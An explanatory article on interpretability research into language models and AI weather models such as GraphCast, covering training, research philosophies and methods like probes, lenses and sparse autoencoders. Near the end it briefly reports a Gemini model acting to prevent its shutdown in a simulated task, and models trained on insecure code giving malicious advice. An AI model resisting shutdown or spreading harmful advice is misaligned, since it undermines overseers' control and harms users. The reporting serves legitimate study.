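# Interpretability as a way to find out what language models and weather models have learned

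## What are the two kinds of model, and what could there be to find inside them?

Interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain what the networks do. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers design the chain, but an automatic procedure sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on a large body of data. The resulting trained model may forecast a storm or finish a sentence very well, but nobody, including its designers, can state the rules it follows.

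Language models and AI weather models are both trained models in this sense. Each predicts a part of the world that scientists also try to explain, called its target system. The target system is human language for a language model and the atmosphere for a weather model. A model that predicts its target system well may have learned something about how that system works, and researchers can use interpretability to look for what it learned.

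### How the models work

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". To produce longer text, software picks one of the probable fragments, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

An AI weather model treats the state of the atmosphere in much the same way. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind model of the same name, which takes the two most recent states of the global weather, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours ahead. A state is a grid of 1,038,240 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has five quantities at the surface, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, and six more, including wind and humidity, at each of 37 pressure levels, for a total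 of 227. Running the model forty times, each time using the previous output as input, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

GraphCast has 36.7 million weights and consists of three parts. The first part, the encoder, maps the grid data onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe and computes a list of 512 numbers for each node. Each list is an activation vector, which is the set of numbers a model holds at one layer for one input position. A position is a place on the globe in GraphCast and a word fragment in a language model.

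The second part, the processor, revises these vectors in 16 layers. A layer is one step in the fixed sequence of computations from input to prediction. In each layer, a small network computes a message along every edge of the mesh from the edge's own vector and the activation vectors of the two nodes it connects. A second small network combines the sum of the messages arriving at each node with the node's current vector, and GraphCast adds the result to that vector. To build the mesh, the designers started with an icosahedron, which has 12 corners, and split every triangular face into four, repeating this for a total of six rounds. They kept the edges from every stage, including the very long early ones, so that information can cross an ocean in a few layers. The last part, the decoder, reads the three mesh nodes around each grid point and computes 227 changes to add to the latest state at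 that point.

Most language models are transformers, a design in which each layer lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, in proportions that the layer computes from the vectors themselves. An output stage turns the last vector into probabilities. For all the differences, the two kinds of model have a common skeleton, which Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, write for weather models as

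X(i+1) = X(i) + F(X(i)),

where X(i) stands for the activation vectors after layer i and F for what the next layer computes from them. No layer starts afresh. Each adds an increment to a running total, and for this reason methods that researchers developed on language models often carry over to weather models.

Two other weather models appear repeatedly in this literature. Aurora is a transformer with 1.3 billion weights and 48 processor layers, according to Beylich and colleagues. Pangu-Weather chains four separately trained transformers, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead.

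### Training by error reduction

Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless. Training then repeats one cycle. The model makes a prediction for an example from the data, a formula (the loss) measures how far the prediction missed, and a separate algorithm nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the miss smaller. In its simplest form the rule replaces each weight w by

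w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η a small step size. A language model goes through its prediction task trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

The usual loss for a language model is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. The loss is near zero when p is close to one and large when p is close to zero. For GraphCast, Lam and colleagues squared the difference between the predicted and recorded values of every quantity at every grid point and averaged the squares, giving more weight to larger grid cells and to the dense air at low altitude. They began by training the model on single six-hour steps and ended with chains of twelve steps, which cover three days. Training took about 311,000 rounds of adjustment and about four weeks on 32 specialised processors.

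Neither formula contains a rule of grammar or a law of motion. AI weather models learn to reproduce a dataset "without regard to prior physical knowledge", in the words of *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026). This is true of the loss, but GraphCast's designers supplied some physical knowledge through the input, which includes incoming sunlight, terrain height and a map of land and sea.

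AI weather models are usually trained on ERA5, a complete gridded record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Weather stations, balloons and satellites do not cover the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF fills the gaps by reanalysis, which combines past observations with earlier forecasts from a physics-based model. Such a model is a program that uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how the atmosphere changes over time. Lam and colleagues developed GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on later years.

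### AI forecasts beside physics-based ones

These models are now used in operational forecasting. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF began running its own AI model, the AIFS, alongside its physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS outperforms leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at once to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025).

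*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison from the World Meteorological Organization, collected ten-day forecasts for 2024 from 11 institutions. For temperature at the 500 hPa level, roughly halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere, the AI models that copy GraphCast's design had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, the most accurate of the physics-based group. ECMWF's own AI model had smaller errors than either. But the AI models supply only some of the quantities that weather services need, make tropical cyclones too weak, and produce forecasts that are too smooth.

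AI weather models have not replaced physics-based ones. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that the best AI models depend on physics-based models for their training data and, in general, for the starting state of each forecast.

### Three things a weather model might have learned

What, then, did training put into the weights? Beylich and colleagues name three possibilities for weather models.

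On the pessimistic view, the models interpolate statistically among situations in the training data. A forecaster could do a crude version of this by hand, by finding past days that resemble today and averaging what followed. GraphCast cannot do this literally. Its training data, from 1979 to 2015, contain about 54,000 six-hourly states with some 236 million values each, or roughly 350,000 values for every weight in the model. Neighbouring values are highly redundant, so this ratio overstates the compression needed, but the weights still have no room for an archive of past weather. They could hold a compressed statistical summary of it, so GraphCast could still be interpolating in that looser sense.

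The second possibility is that the models implicitly solve the known physical equations. ECMWF's physics-based model takes 48 steps of 450 seconds each to cover the six hours that GraphCast covers in one pass through 16 layers. If GraphCast solves the same equations, it must use some shortcut, so a researcher looking inside it would probably not find the textbook procedure laid out layer by layer.

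Beylich and colleagues find the third possibility the most intriguing: a new representation of the physics, which might teach meteorologists something once they understood it. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) propose a candidate in *The physics of AI weather models*. They treat the activation vector at each mesh point as the position of a particle in a high-dimensional space, and they hypothesise that the layers move these particles towards the minimum of a learned quantity analogous to free energy in thermodynamics. In support, they cite evidence that AI models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways. The similarity is suggestive, but one would expect roughly that of models trained on the same reanalysis with similar losses. In slides with the same title, Craig and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and leave open what the coordinates of the particle space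 mean.

The same three possibilities exist for language models. A model might prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by interpolation, because similar strings of words in its training text were followed by "are". It might have learned the rule that linguists would give, that a verb agrees with the head noun of its subject ("keys") rather than the nearest noun ("cabinet"). Or it might use categories that serve the same purpose as grammatical ones but don't match any in a published grammar.

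A single model may also mix interpolation and rules, perhaps using one for grammatical agreement and the other for arithmetic. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found language models following different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that look arbitrary.

### Why forecast skill does not settle the matter

Beating the physics-based forecast does not prove that a weather model has learned the physics. A skill score compares the model's outputs with a record of the weather, and different internal procedures can give the same outputs. Similarly, a child who has memorised the multiplication table will score as well as one who can multiply, provided the test only uses sums from the table.

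An unphysical forecast can also get the better score. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances, and the other will stay dry. A forecaster who names one town is exactly right half the time and wrong about both towns the other half, with a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200, so the average is 100. A forecaster who predicts 5 millimetres for both always has a squared error of 5² + 5² = 50. The second forecast scores better, though it describes weather that will not occur. In general, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible futures, and Beucler and colleagues say this is why models trained with such a loss favour smooth forecasts.

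In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, the China Meteorological Administration's AI model had the lowest temperature errors beyond day seven. It achieved this by suppressing the less predictable motions, and by day ten its winds had lost significant energy even at scales of around 8,000 kilometres. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues therefore treat competitive scores as necessary but not sufficient for a good model.

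Tests outside the range of the training data are better at showing whether a model has learned an approximation to the equations or is interpolating from its training data. Physics-based models can outperform learned models on record-breaking extremes. But a learned model's failure on such a test would not by itself prove that it interpolates, because a good approximation to the equations could also fail outside the range where it holds. Telling these possibilities apart requires examining the model's computation.

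### The model and its target system

Examining the computation shows what the model computes, but a finding about this can be entirely correct and still show nothing about the target system.

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) searched GraphCast's activation vectors for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, usually as directions in the space of those vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Some of the features they found follow the pattern of GraphCast's own mesh. These features are real, but they reflect the icosahedron that engineers chose for the mesh and correspond to nothing in the atmosphere.

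MacMillan and Ouellette also ran the same search on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. They found features with daily and seasonal cycles there too, because the input data have such cycles. A daily cycle in the trained model is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything about day and night in training. The trained model's features did match atmospheric phenomena much better than the random model's, but even a good match needs careful interpretation. MacMillan and Ouellette note that a feature active around hurricanes might only be detecting strong rotation in the air at certain latitudes.

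Reanalysis adds a further gap between model and atmosphere. Lam and colleagues note that the true state of the weather is unobserved and that GraphCast learns from an approximation to it, the ERA5 reanalysis. Beucler and colleagues observe that ERA5 misrepresents the intensity of tropical cyclones and that the AI models trained on it also have trouble with intensity. Someone who worked out exactly how such a model represents a cyclone's strength might therefore be describing a fault of ERA5. ERA5 also comes partly from a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between observations. If researchers found the known equations inside GraphCast, the equations might have come from that physics-based model, so finding them would not independently confirm the physics.

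For language, the gap is between text and speakers. A language model learns from collected writing, which is an unrepresentative sample of what people say. Suppose researchers establish that a model computes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural and uses the result to choose the verb. This shows that the information can be recovered from text and is useful for predicting text. Finding out whether human speakers choose their verbs in the same way requires evidence from people.

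## Why study a trained model as a biologist studies an organism?

Before anyone can ask what a model's computations reveal about language or the atmosphere, someone has to find those computations. Many of the researchers who try describe their work as a kind of biology. The comparison carries an argument about method, which has four steps:

1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and the loss depends only on the model's predictions. It places no condition on how the model arrives at them.
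2. A simple procedure of this sort, repeated many times over rich data, can produce intricate mechanisms, as natural selection has done in living things.
3. Nobody designed these mechanisms, so no blueprint of them exists.
4. Anyone who wants to know the mechanisms must therefore look for them in the trained model, by observing it under many conditions, taking it apart and altering it to see what changes.

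*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison with evolution explicitly, and others have made similar comparisons. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

The argument depends only on the fact that neither evolution nor training starts from a description of the mechanism it produces. The two processes differ in other ways, since mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error.

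Two steps in this argument are open to challenge. First, training can produce intricate mechanisms but isn't guaranteed to, and if a model held only a compressed statistical summary of its training data, there would be little to dissect. Second, physicists have often understood complicated systems without taking them apart, so dissection may not be the only way to understand a model.

### From image neurons to language models

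*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is an early statement of the biological programme. Its authors worked at OpenAI on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They proposed spending thousands of hours studying single neurons, units that each compute one number from a weighted sum of numbers in the previous layer. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues compared the change to the arrival of the microscope, which let biologists study cells.

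Olah and colleagues also borrowed a form of argument from biology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. In the same spirit, Olah and colleagues offered three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. They proposed that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors, that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different models.

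Their work on one family of neurons illustrates the method. Each neuron responds to curved edges at a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues collected the photographs that produced the strongest responses and found curves at the expected angle. They also tested the neurons with drawn curves, and found that straight lines and sharp corners produced only weak responses. When they rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as the neuron for the next orientation responded more strongly. They then read the incoming weights and found the strong positive ones arranged in a curve. Finally, they checked their understanding by building curve detectors from scratch, setting every weight by hand, which few biologists could do with an organ. These detectors behaved much like the originals.

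Observation also turned up features that Olah and colleagues had not anticipated. Some neurons in InceptionV1, for example, respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. In retrospect, such a feature made sense as a way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

Five years later, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Its neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used this network to draw attribution graphs, which show which features influenced one another and the output for a given input. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing features in the original model. Their cases include how the model makes a two-step inference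 about geography and how it chooses a rhyme before starting a line.

By January 2026 the comparison had reached the general press. Josh Batson, one of the researchers on that project, told MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) that language models are grown or evolved, and that studying them is "very much a biological type of analysis". The same article reports an Anthropic experiment which found that one part of Claude supplies the colour of bananas and a different part supplies the judgement that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Claude does not simply check the sentence against its stored information about bananas. The answers alone would not reveal this, because they would be correct either way. Batson suggests that a model's contradictory answers may come from different parts of it, much as page 5 and page 17 of a book may disagree.

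### Development as evidence

Biologists study how an organism grows as well as how the adult works, and Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, thinks interpretability researchers should likewise study how a model develops during training. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps during training.

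Her reason is that a trained model may contain vestigial structures, which formed early in training and no longer help. For example, networks that classify images often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. When researchers kept such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, so the presence of these neurons doesn't show that the network needs them.

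The example also matters for experiments on finished models. Suppose a researcher switches off a neuron and the model gets worse at French. The neuron might be part of the model's machinery for French, or it might interact so strongly with the rest of the network that switching it off damages many abilities. Saphra argues that the training history can help to distinguish these cases, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. One language model trained to fill in missing words developed a particular internal structure and then improved rapidly on difficult points of grammar. Such timing is evidence that researchers cannot get from the finished model alone, though it is not proof, since some third change could have caused both.

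Researchers can also use random variation, because training runs that start from different random weights produce different models. Saphra and her colleagues compared many such models to see whether those with a given structure also generalised in a given way. A link that holds across many models supports a stronger claim than a finding in one.

Limited access hinders this kind of study, because companies rarely release a model's intermediate states from training and almost never release more than one training run of a large model. Weather models may be better subjects in this respect. GraphCast is small enough that a well-equipped group could in principle train it several times, which is not feasible for the largest language models.

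### A natural science of artificial, formal objects

In other respects a trained model is very unlike an organism. A researcher with access to the weights can read every internal value during a run, repeat the run, and change any single number and then change it back. A physiologist who removes an organ cannot experiment this freely. Thomas Fel, who works on image models, prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box". In Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, he says that researchers can see all the numbers but don't yet know what they mean.

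The basic unit of interpretability, the feature, is also less clearly defined than the cell is in biology. A cell has a membrane, so biologists can usually agree on where it ends. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as their tools improve.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "the strange science". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that seeks causal explanations of a model's internal workings. They consider it a natural science because its practitioners make observations, propose conjectures and try to refute them. But the objects it studies are artificial, since people made them, and formal, since a neural network is a mathematical function. Physicists start from observed phenomena and look for a formula, whereas interpretability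 researchers already have the formula, with every constant in it, and experiment to find out why it works.

Researchers need experiments to explain a trained model even when they have its weights. Anyone with GraphCast's weights can calculate its output for any input, but the calculation does not explain why the model succeeds on weather that was not in its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an explanation as a compression that makes a phenomenon intelligible. A zip file does not qualify, because it is shorter than the document it encodes but no easier to understand.

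Full access to a model allows a strict test of an explanation. Suppose an explanation predicts that the model's layers will compute the intermediate values s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and they actually compute x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the explanation faithful to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ over a chosen range of inputs. Matching the model's outputs is not enough. One person may work out 99 × 7 as 700 − 7 and another as 630 + 63. Both get 693, but their intermediate numbers differ, so a description of the first person's method would be false of the second's.

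The definition is harder to apply to a real model. An explanation might refer to "the subject is plural" or "a cyclone lies to the west", while the model contains lists of hundreds of numbers. Someone has to decide how to translate between the two, and a bad translation can make a false explanation appear to fit. Complete data also doesn't automatically lead to understanding. Neuroscientists once tried their standard methods on a microprocessor whose every connection they knew, with disappointing results.

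### The physicist's alternative

Batson says that his kind of analysis is "not like math or physics". Some physicists think it should be. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody needs to follow them to predict how it behaves. For an ideal gas,

pV = nRT,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. A catalogue of molecular paths would be accurate and enormous, and the law would be very hard to see in it. A physicist may suspect that lists of millions of features are a catalogue of this kind.

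There are some signs that simple laws exist. The loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve, close to a power law, as its designers add weights and training data. Mao and colleagues reported in 2024 that many deep networks explore the same low-dimensional region during training. Craig and colleagues have proposed a law of this kind for weather models; they hypothesise that the layers minimise something like free energy. If this were confirmed, it would explain why models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways, which a list of the features in GraphCast could not do.

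However, a general law may leave out the detail someone wants to know. We can't predict where a given molecule will go from temperature, which describes the average motion of molecules. Similarly, we can't use a law relating loss to size to determine whether a model chose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because it had identified the subject. Many harmful failures of language models are also narrow and may depend on a single oddly worded request, so a quantity averaged over the whole model would probably not reveal them.

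The choice between a biologist's approach and a physicist's depends partly on the question. To find out whether a model represents grammatical number or the rotation of a storm, researchers have to look closely at particular activation vectors. Why separately trained models resemble each other probably needs a more general explanation.

### Levels of explanation from cognitive science

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, look to cognitive science for guidance because it has long faced similar questions about the human brain. In the 1950s, behaviourism dominated academic psychology and tried to explain human behaviour entirely through stimulus and response. It failed to account for language learning, problem-solving and working memory, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and information processing. Davies and Khakzar argue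 that most deep learning research is still behaviourist, because it studies only what models do, and that interpretability could bring about a similar change.

They rely on a scheme that David Marr published in 1982 for analysing any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level concerns the physical or software machinery that carries out those steps.

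GraphCast illustrates the scheme. At the computational level, it turns two states of the atmosphere into a prediction of the state six hours later. At the level of implementation, it performs a known series of arithmetic operations on specialised processors. Nobody knows the algorithm it uses. Neuroscientists usually have to investigate the brain's machinery and algorithms at the same time, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we already know essentially everything about a neural network's machinery.

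Davies and Khakzar divide work on the algorithmic level into two kinds. Semantic interpretation is the study of which properties a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation is the study of what operations it performs on them. Finding a feature in GraphCast that is active around hurricanes is a semantic discovery. It is a common mistake to assume that later layers therefore use the feature to forecast the hurricane's path. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether they do, or whether they use the feature at all.

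This division of questions is an advantage over the biology analogy, which offers none. But borrowed words like "belief" and "knowledge" can mislead, because they suggest a single coherent mind, and the banana experiment gives some reason to doubt that a language model has one. In practice the approaches overlap a good deal. Lindsey and colleagues write about cells and microscopes, but they are often looking for the representations and algorithms that Davies and Khakzar have in mind.

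### What do researchers want from it?

Concern about safety motivates much of the funding and work in this field. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, and MIT Technology Review notes that without knowing how the models work, it is hard to prevent false answers or judge when to trust the models. In one of its examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Dan Mossing and his colleagues at OpenAI examined the insides of models given this kind of narrow, harmful training and found ten parts associated with toxic or sarcastic personas. The training had strengthened all ten, which explained why the bad behaviour spread.

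Another motive is scientific. According to a commentary on *Zoom In*, Olah believes that machine learning should resemble the natural sciences and seek understanding first. Others want to use models to study something else, such as the brain. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) proposes that neuroscientists treat AI models as geneticists treat fruit flies, as convenient systems to disturb and modify, even though nobody built the models to explain the brain.

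These motives set different standards of success. Lindsey and colleagues describe their findings as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a certain mechanism operates in certain contexts. Such evidence can be a good scientific result, but it offers little reassurance to someone who has to decide whether a model is safe, because the model may have a dangerous mechanism that nobody found.

Meteorologists have their own practical and scientific reasons to study trained models. When an AI model and a physics-based model disagree about a storm unlike any in the training data, a forecaster can't decide which to trust from the AI model's good average score alone. Evidence about how the AI model produced that forecast might help. Engineers could use the same kind of evidence to improve the models. For instance, MacMillan and Ouellette found features in GraphCast that follow its mesh, which raises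 the question of whether the mesh also distorts its forecasts. Meteorologists also hope to discover new physics by studying a model. This is the most demanding use of interpretability, because the finding must be true of the atmosphere as well as the model.

### Is complete reverse engineering a sensible aim?

Programmers can sometimes recover the logic of a compiled program, which exists only as machine instructions, by working backwards. Researchers have often defined mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to do this for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the project is intractable unless humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

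Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that neural networks are complex systems, like brains or economies, and that a model that fills a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended starting from patterns in the model as a whole and working down only as far as necessary. The size of the models supports their argument. MIT Technology Review calculates that a language model's 200 billion weights, printed in 14-point type, would cover 46 square miles (about 119 square kilometres), roughly the area of San Francisco. Mossing told the magazine that nobody can ever fully grasp such an object. By the same measure, GraphCast's weights would cover only about two hectares.

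Experience led Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give up complete reverse engineering as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how they turned to specific problems on which they could measure progress. Nanda told MIT Technology Review that the hope of fully explaining these models had not "gone super well", but that partial understanding is often useful.

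In one case Nanda studied, Google's model Gemini acted to prevent people from switching it off during a simulated task. He and his colleagues used several interpretability tools and concluded that the model was confused about which of its instructions had priority, though some observers had attributed the behaviour to a drive to survive. When the researchers changed the instructions so that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the behaviour stopped. This change directly tested their conclusion, which they had reached without a complete account of Gemini.

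The results of the more ambitious programme are mixed. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. They also warn that their examples are a biased sample.

Cammarata, who helped begin the programme and co-wrote *Zoom In*, gives the most optimistic reply in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the field became discouraged because of a misreading. *Zoom In* had presented a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread across unrelated neurons for dogs. This became a standard example of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Cammarata now says the example was an error, because nothing later in the network uses the supposedly hidden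 car feature.

He attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's last layers to faults in the model's design and to weak tools. After a few standard improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90% of the units he counts have one main function and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable.

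If these figures hold up, they remove one of the main reasons for pessimism, but they are preliminary. Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. His employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay. A list of what each neuron responds to would also explain little about how millions of neurons work together. In Davies and Khakzar's terms, it would answer the semantic question but leave most of the algorithmic one open.

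Biologists can explain in detail how a living cell copies its DNA, even though no one has a complete account of the cell. Similarly, a well-tested account of how GraphCast tracks a cyclone would be worth having even if most of the model's weights remained unexplained. But the unexplained part may also contain a second mechanism for the same task. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used two-step reasoning and a shortcut in parallel to name a state capital.

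## How do researchers read what a model computes?

Researchers need far more evidence to show that a model reached one answer by two routes at once, as Lindsey and colleagues did for state capitals, than to show that it holds some piece of information. Most of the evidence in this field comes from five methods, listed here in rough order of how much they can establish: linear probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders, interventions and attribution graphs. The first three only read a model's internal values. An intervention changes those values, and an attribution graph proposes a chain of causes that interventions can test.

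### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activation vectors. The researcher first needs many inputs with labels that say whether the property is present. For each input, the probe multiplies every number in the activation vector by a weight of its own, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · v + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

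Here v is the activation vector, w is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b but not the model. Since a linear probe can only take a weighted sum, it has little capacity to compute the property itself. If it succeeds on inputs outside its training data, the property must lie, at least roughly, along one direction in the space of activation vectors.

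MacMillan and Ouellette used probes to look for tropical cyclones in GraphCast. Their labels came from a crowdsourced dataset of weather maps on which people had marked the areas that cyclones covered. They transferred these areas to GraphCast's mesh, so that each node was labeled as inside or outside a cyclone every six hours. Each probe's input was a single number, either one entry of the activation vector or the strength of one feature from a sparse autoencoder, so the probe tested whether that number alone tracks cyclones.

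Cyclones cover very little of the globe, and the data had about 10,000 "no" nodes for every "yes". A probe that always answered "no" would be right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy is useless as a score here. Two other measures are more informative:

precision = true alarms / all alarms,

recall = true alarms / all real cases.

The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

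which is low if either of them is low. Suppose a probe catches 99% of the cyclone nodes and raises a false alarm at only 1% of the others. This sounds excellent, but it means about 100 false alarms for each true one. Precision is then about 1%, and F1 is about 0.02.

By this demanding standard, MacMillan and Ouellette's best single feature had an F1 of 0.48. The best single entry of the activation vector scored 0.01, which they consider no better than a random guess. An F1 of 0.48 can result from different kinds of mistakes. Precision and recall could both be 0.48, or precision could be 0.35 and recall 0.76, in which case the probe would find most cyclones but also raise many false alarms.

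A successful probe shows that an internal value correlates with a property of the input. The later layers may never use that value, or it may track something that merely accompanies the property, as strong rotation accompanies a cyclone. A probe can also fail when the model does hold the information, but in a form that weighing and adding cannot extract. And since the researcher has to choose the property and find labels for it, a probe can only find properties that someone thought to look for.

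### Lenses

A lens needs no labels, because it uses the model's own output stage to interpret activations. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed the first version, the logit lens, for language models. Logits are the raw scores that the output stage gives to each possible next word fragment before converting them into probabilities. The logit lens passes the activation vector from a middle layer straight to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. Repeating this after every layer gives a series of predictions that ends with the model's final one. This works because each layer adds to a running total, so a vector from the middle of the model has the same format as one from the end.

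In a weather model the decoder plays the part of the output stage, and the direct version of the lens is

forecast after layer i = dec(X(i)),

where X(i) again stands for the activation vectors after layer i. The result is a complete set of weather maps.

Beylich and colleagues give two reasons why this direct reading can go wrong. First, the increments accumulate, so the vectors drift steadily away from zero, and the decoder is designed to read the total accumulated by the last layer. Second, different layers may represent the same information along different directions. One layer might in effect rotate all the vectors, and a later layer might rotate them back. The rotation destroys no information, but a decoder applied to the rotated vectors will produce nonsense.

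In 2023 Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to deal with both problems. It puts a translator between the middle layer and the output stage. The translator is an affine transformation, which means that it multiplies the vector by a matrix and then adds a constant:

forecast after layer i = dec(W(i) X(i) + b(i)).

The matrix W(i) realigns the directions, and the constant b(i) corrects the drift. An automatic procedure fits both. For language models, Belrose and colleagues fitted each translator so that the early prediction matched the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

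Beylich and colleagues adapted the tuned lens to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a transformer with 89 million weights that forecasts 24 hours ahead. GraphCast needs 16 translators, one for the vectors that enter the first layer and one for each later stage except the last, where the vectors are already in the form the decoder expects. Each GraphCast translator has about 263,000 adjustable numbers. It applies the same ones at every mesh node and handles each node separately, so it can't move information from one place to another. If the decoded forecast shows that a distant pressure system has begun to influence a region, the model's own layers, or its encoder and decoder, must have carried that influence there. Aurora and ArchesWeather switch to coarser grids partway through and then back to finer ones, so for some layers the researchers had to chain two or three translators together,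 with the model's own grid-refining steps in between.

The lens supports a stronger claim than a probe does, because it shows that a middle layer holds information the model's own output stage can turn into a forecast after a simple realignment. However, the fitting procedure will use anything in the vector that improves the match, including information the remaining layers would have ignored. Beylich and colleagues describe the decoded forecast as the best prediction the model could make at that stage. It estimates what information is available there, but doesn't show that the model actually forms this forecast.

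A lens can also miss information that matters only later. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the output stage at "keys" predicts the next fragment. If the vector at "keys" also records that the word is plural, which the model can use later to choose the verb, the lens may not show it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers using a probe or a lens specify in advance what to read, either a labelled property or the model's output. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without such guidance. Researchers use it instead of examining neurons one at a time because many neurons appear to respond to unrelated things. They call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known example in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

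For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network has more features than neurons and the features' directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* uses simple arithmetic to show why this is useful. With one concept per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons could hold only 1,000 concepts. The article also describes an experiment in which a tiny network fitted five concepts into two neurons.

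Three features in two neurons are enough to show how this works. Give the features the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are arrows of length one at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Now suppose the two neurons read (−0.45, 0.78). To measure how far this vector points along a given direction, multiply the matching entries and add the products. The three results are −0.45, 0.90 and −0.45. Only the second is positive, and 0.9 × d₂ reproduces the vector, so the second feature is active at strength 0.9.

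The feature can't be identified from either neuron alone. The first neuron would also read −0.45 if the third feature were active at 0.9. The second neuron's reading depends on the difference between the strengths of the second and third features, so 0.78 could mean that the second feature is at 0.9 and the third is inactive, or that the second is at 1.0 and the third is at 0.1.

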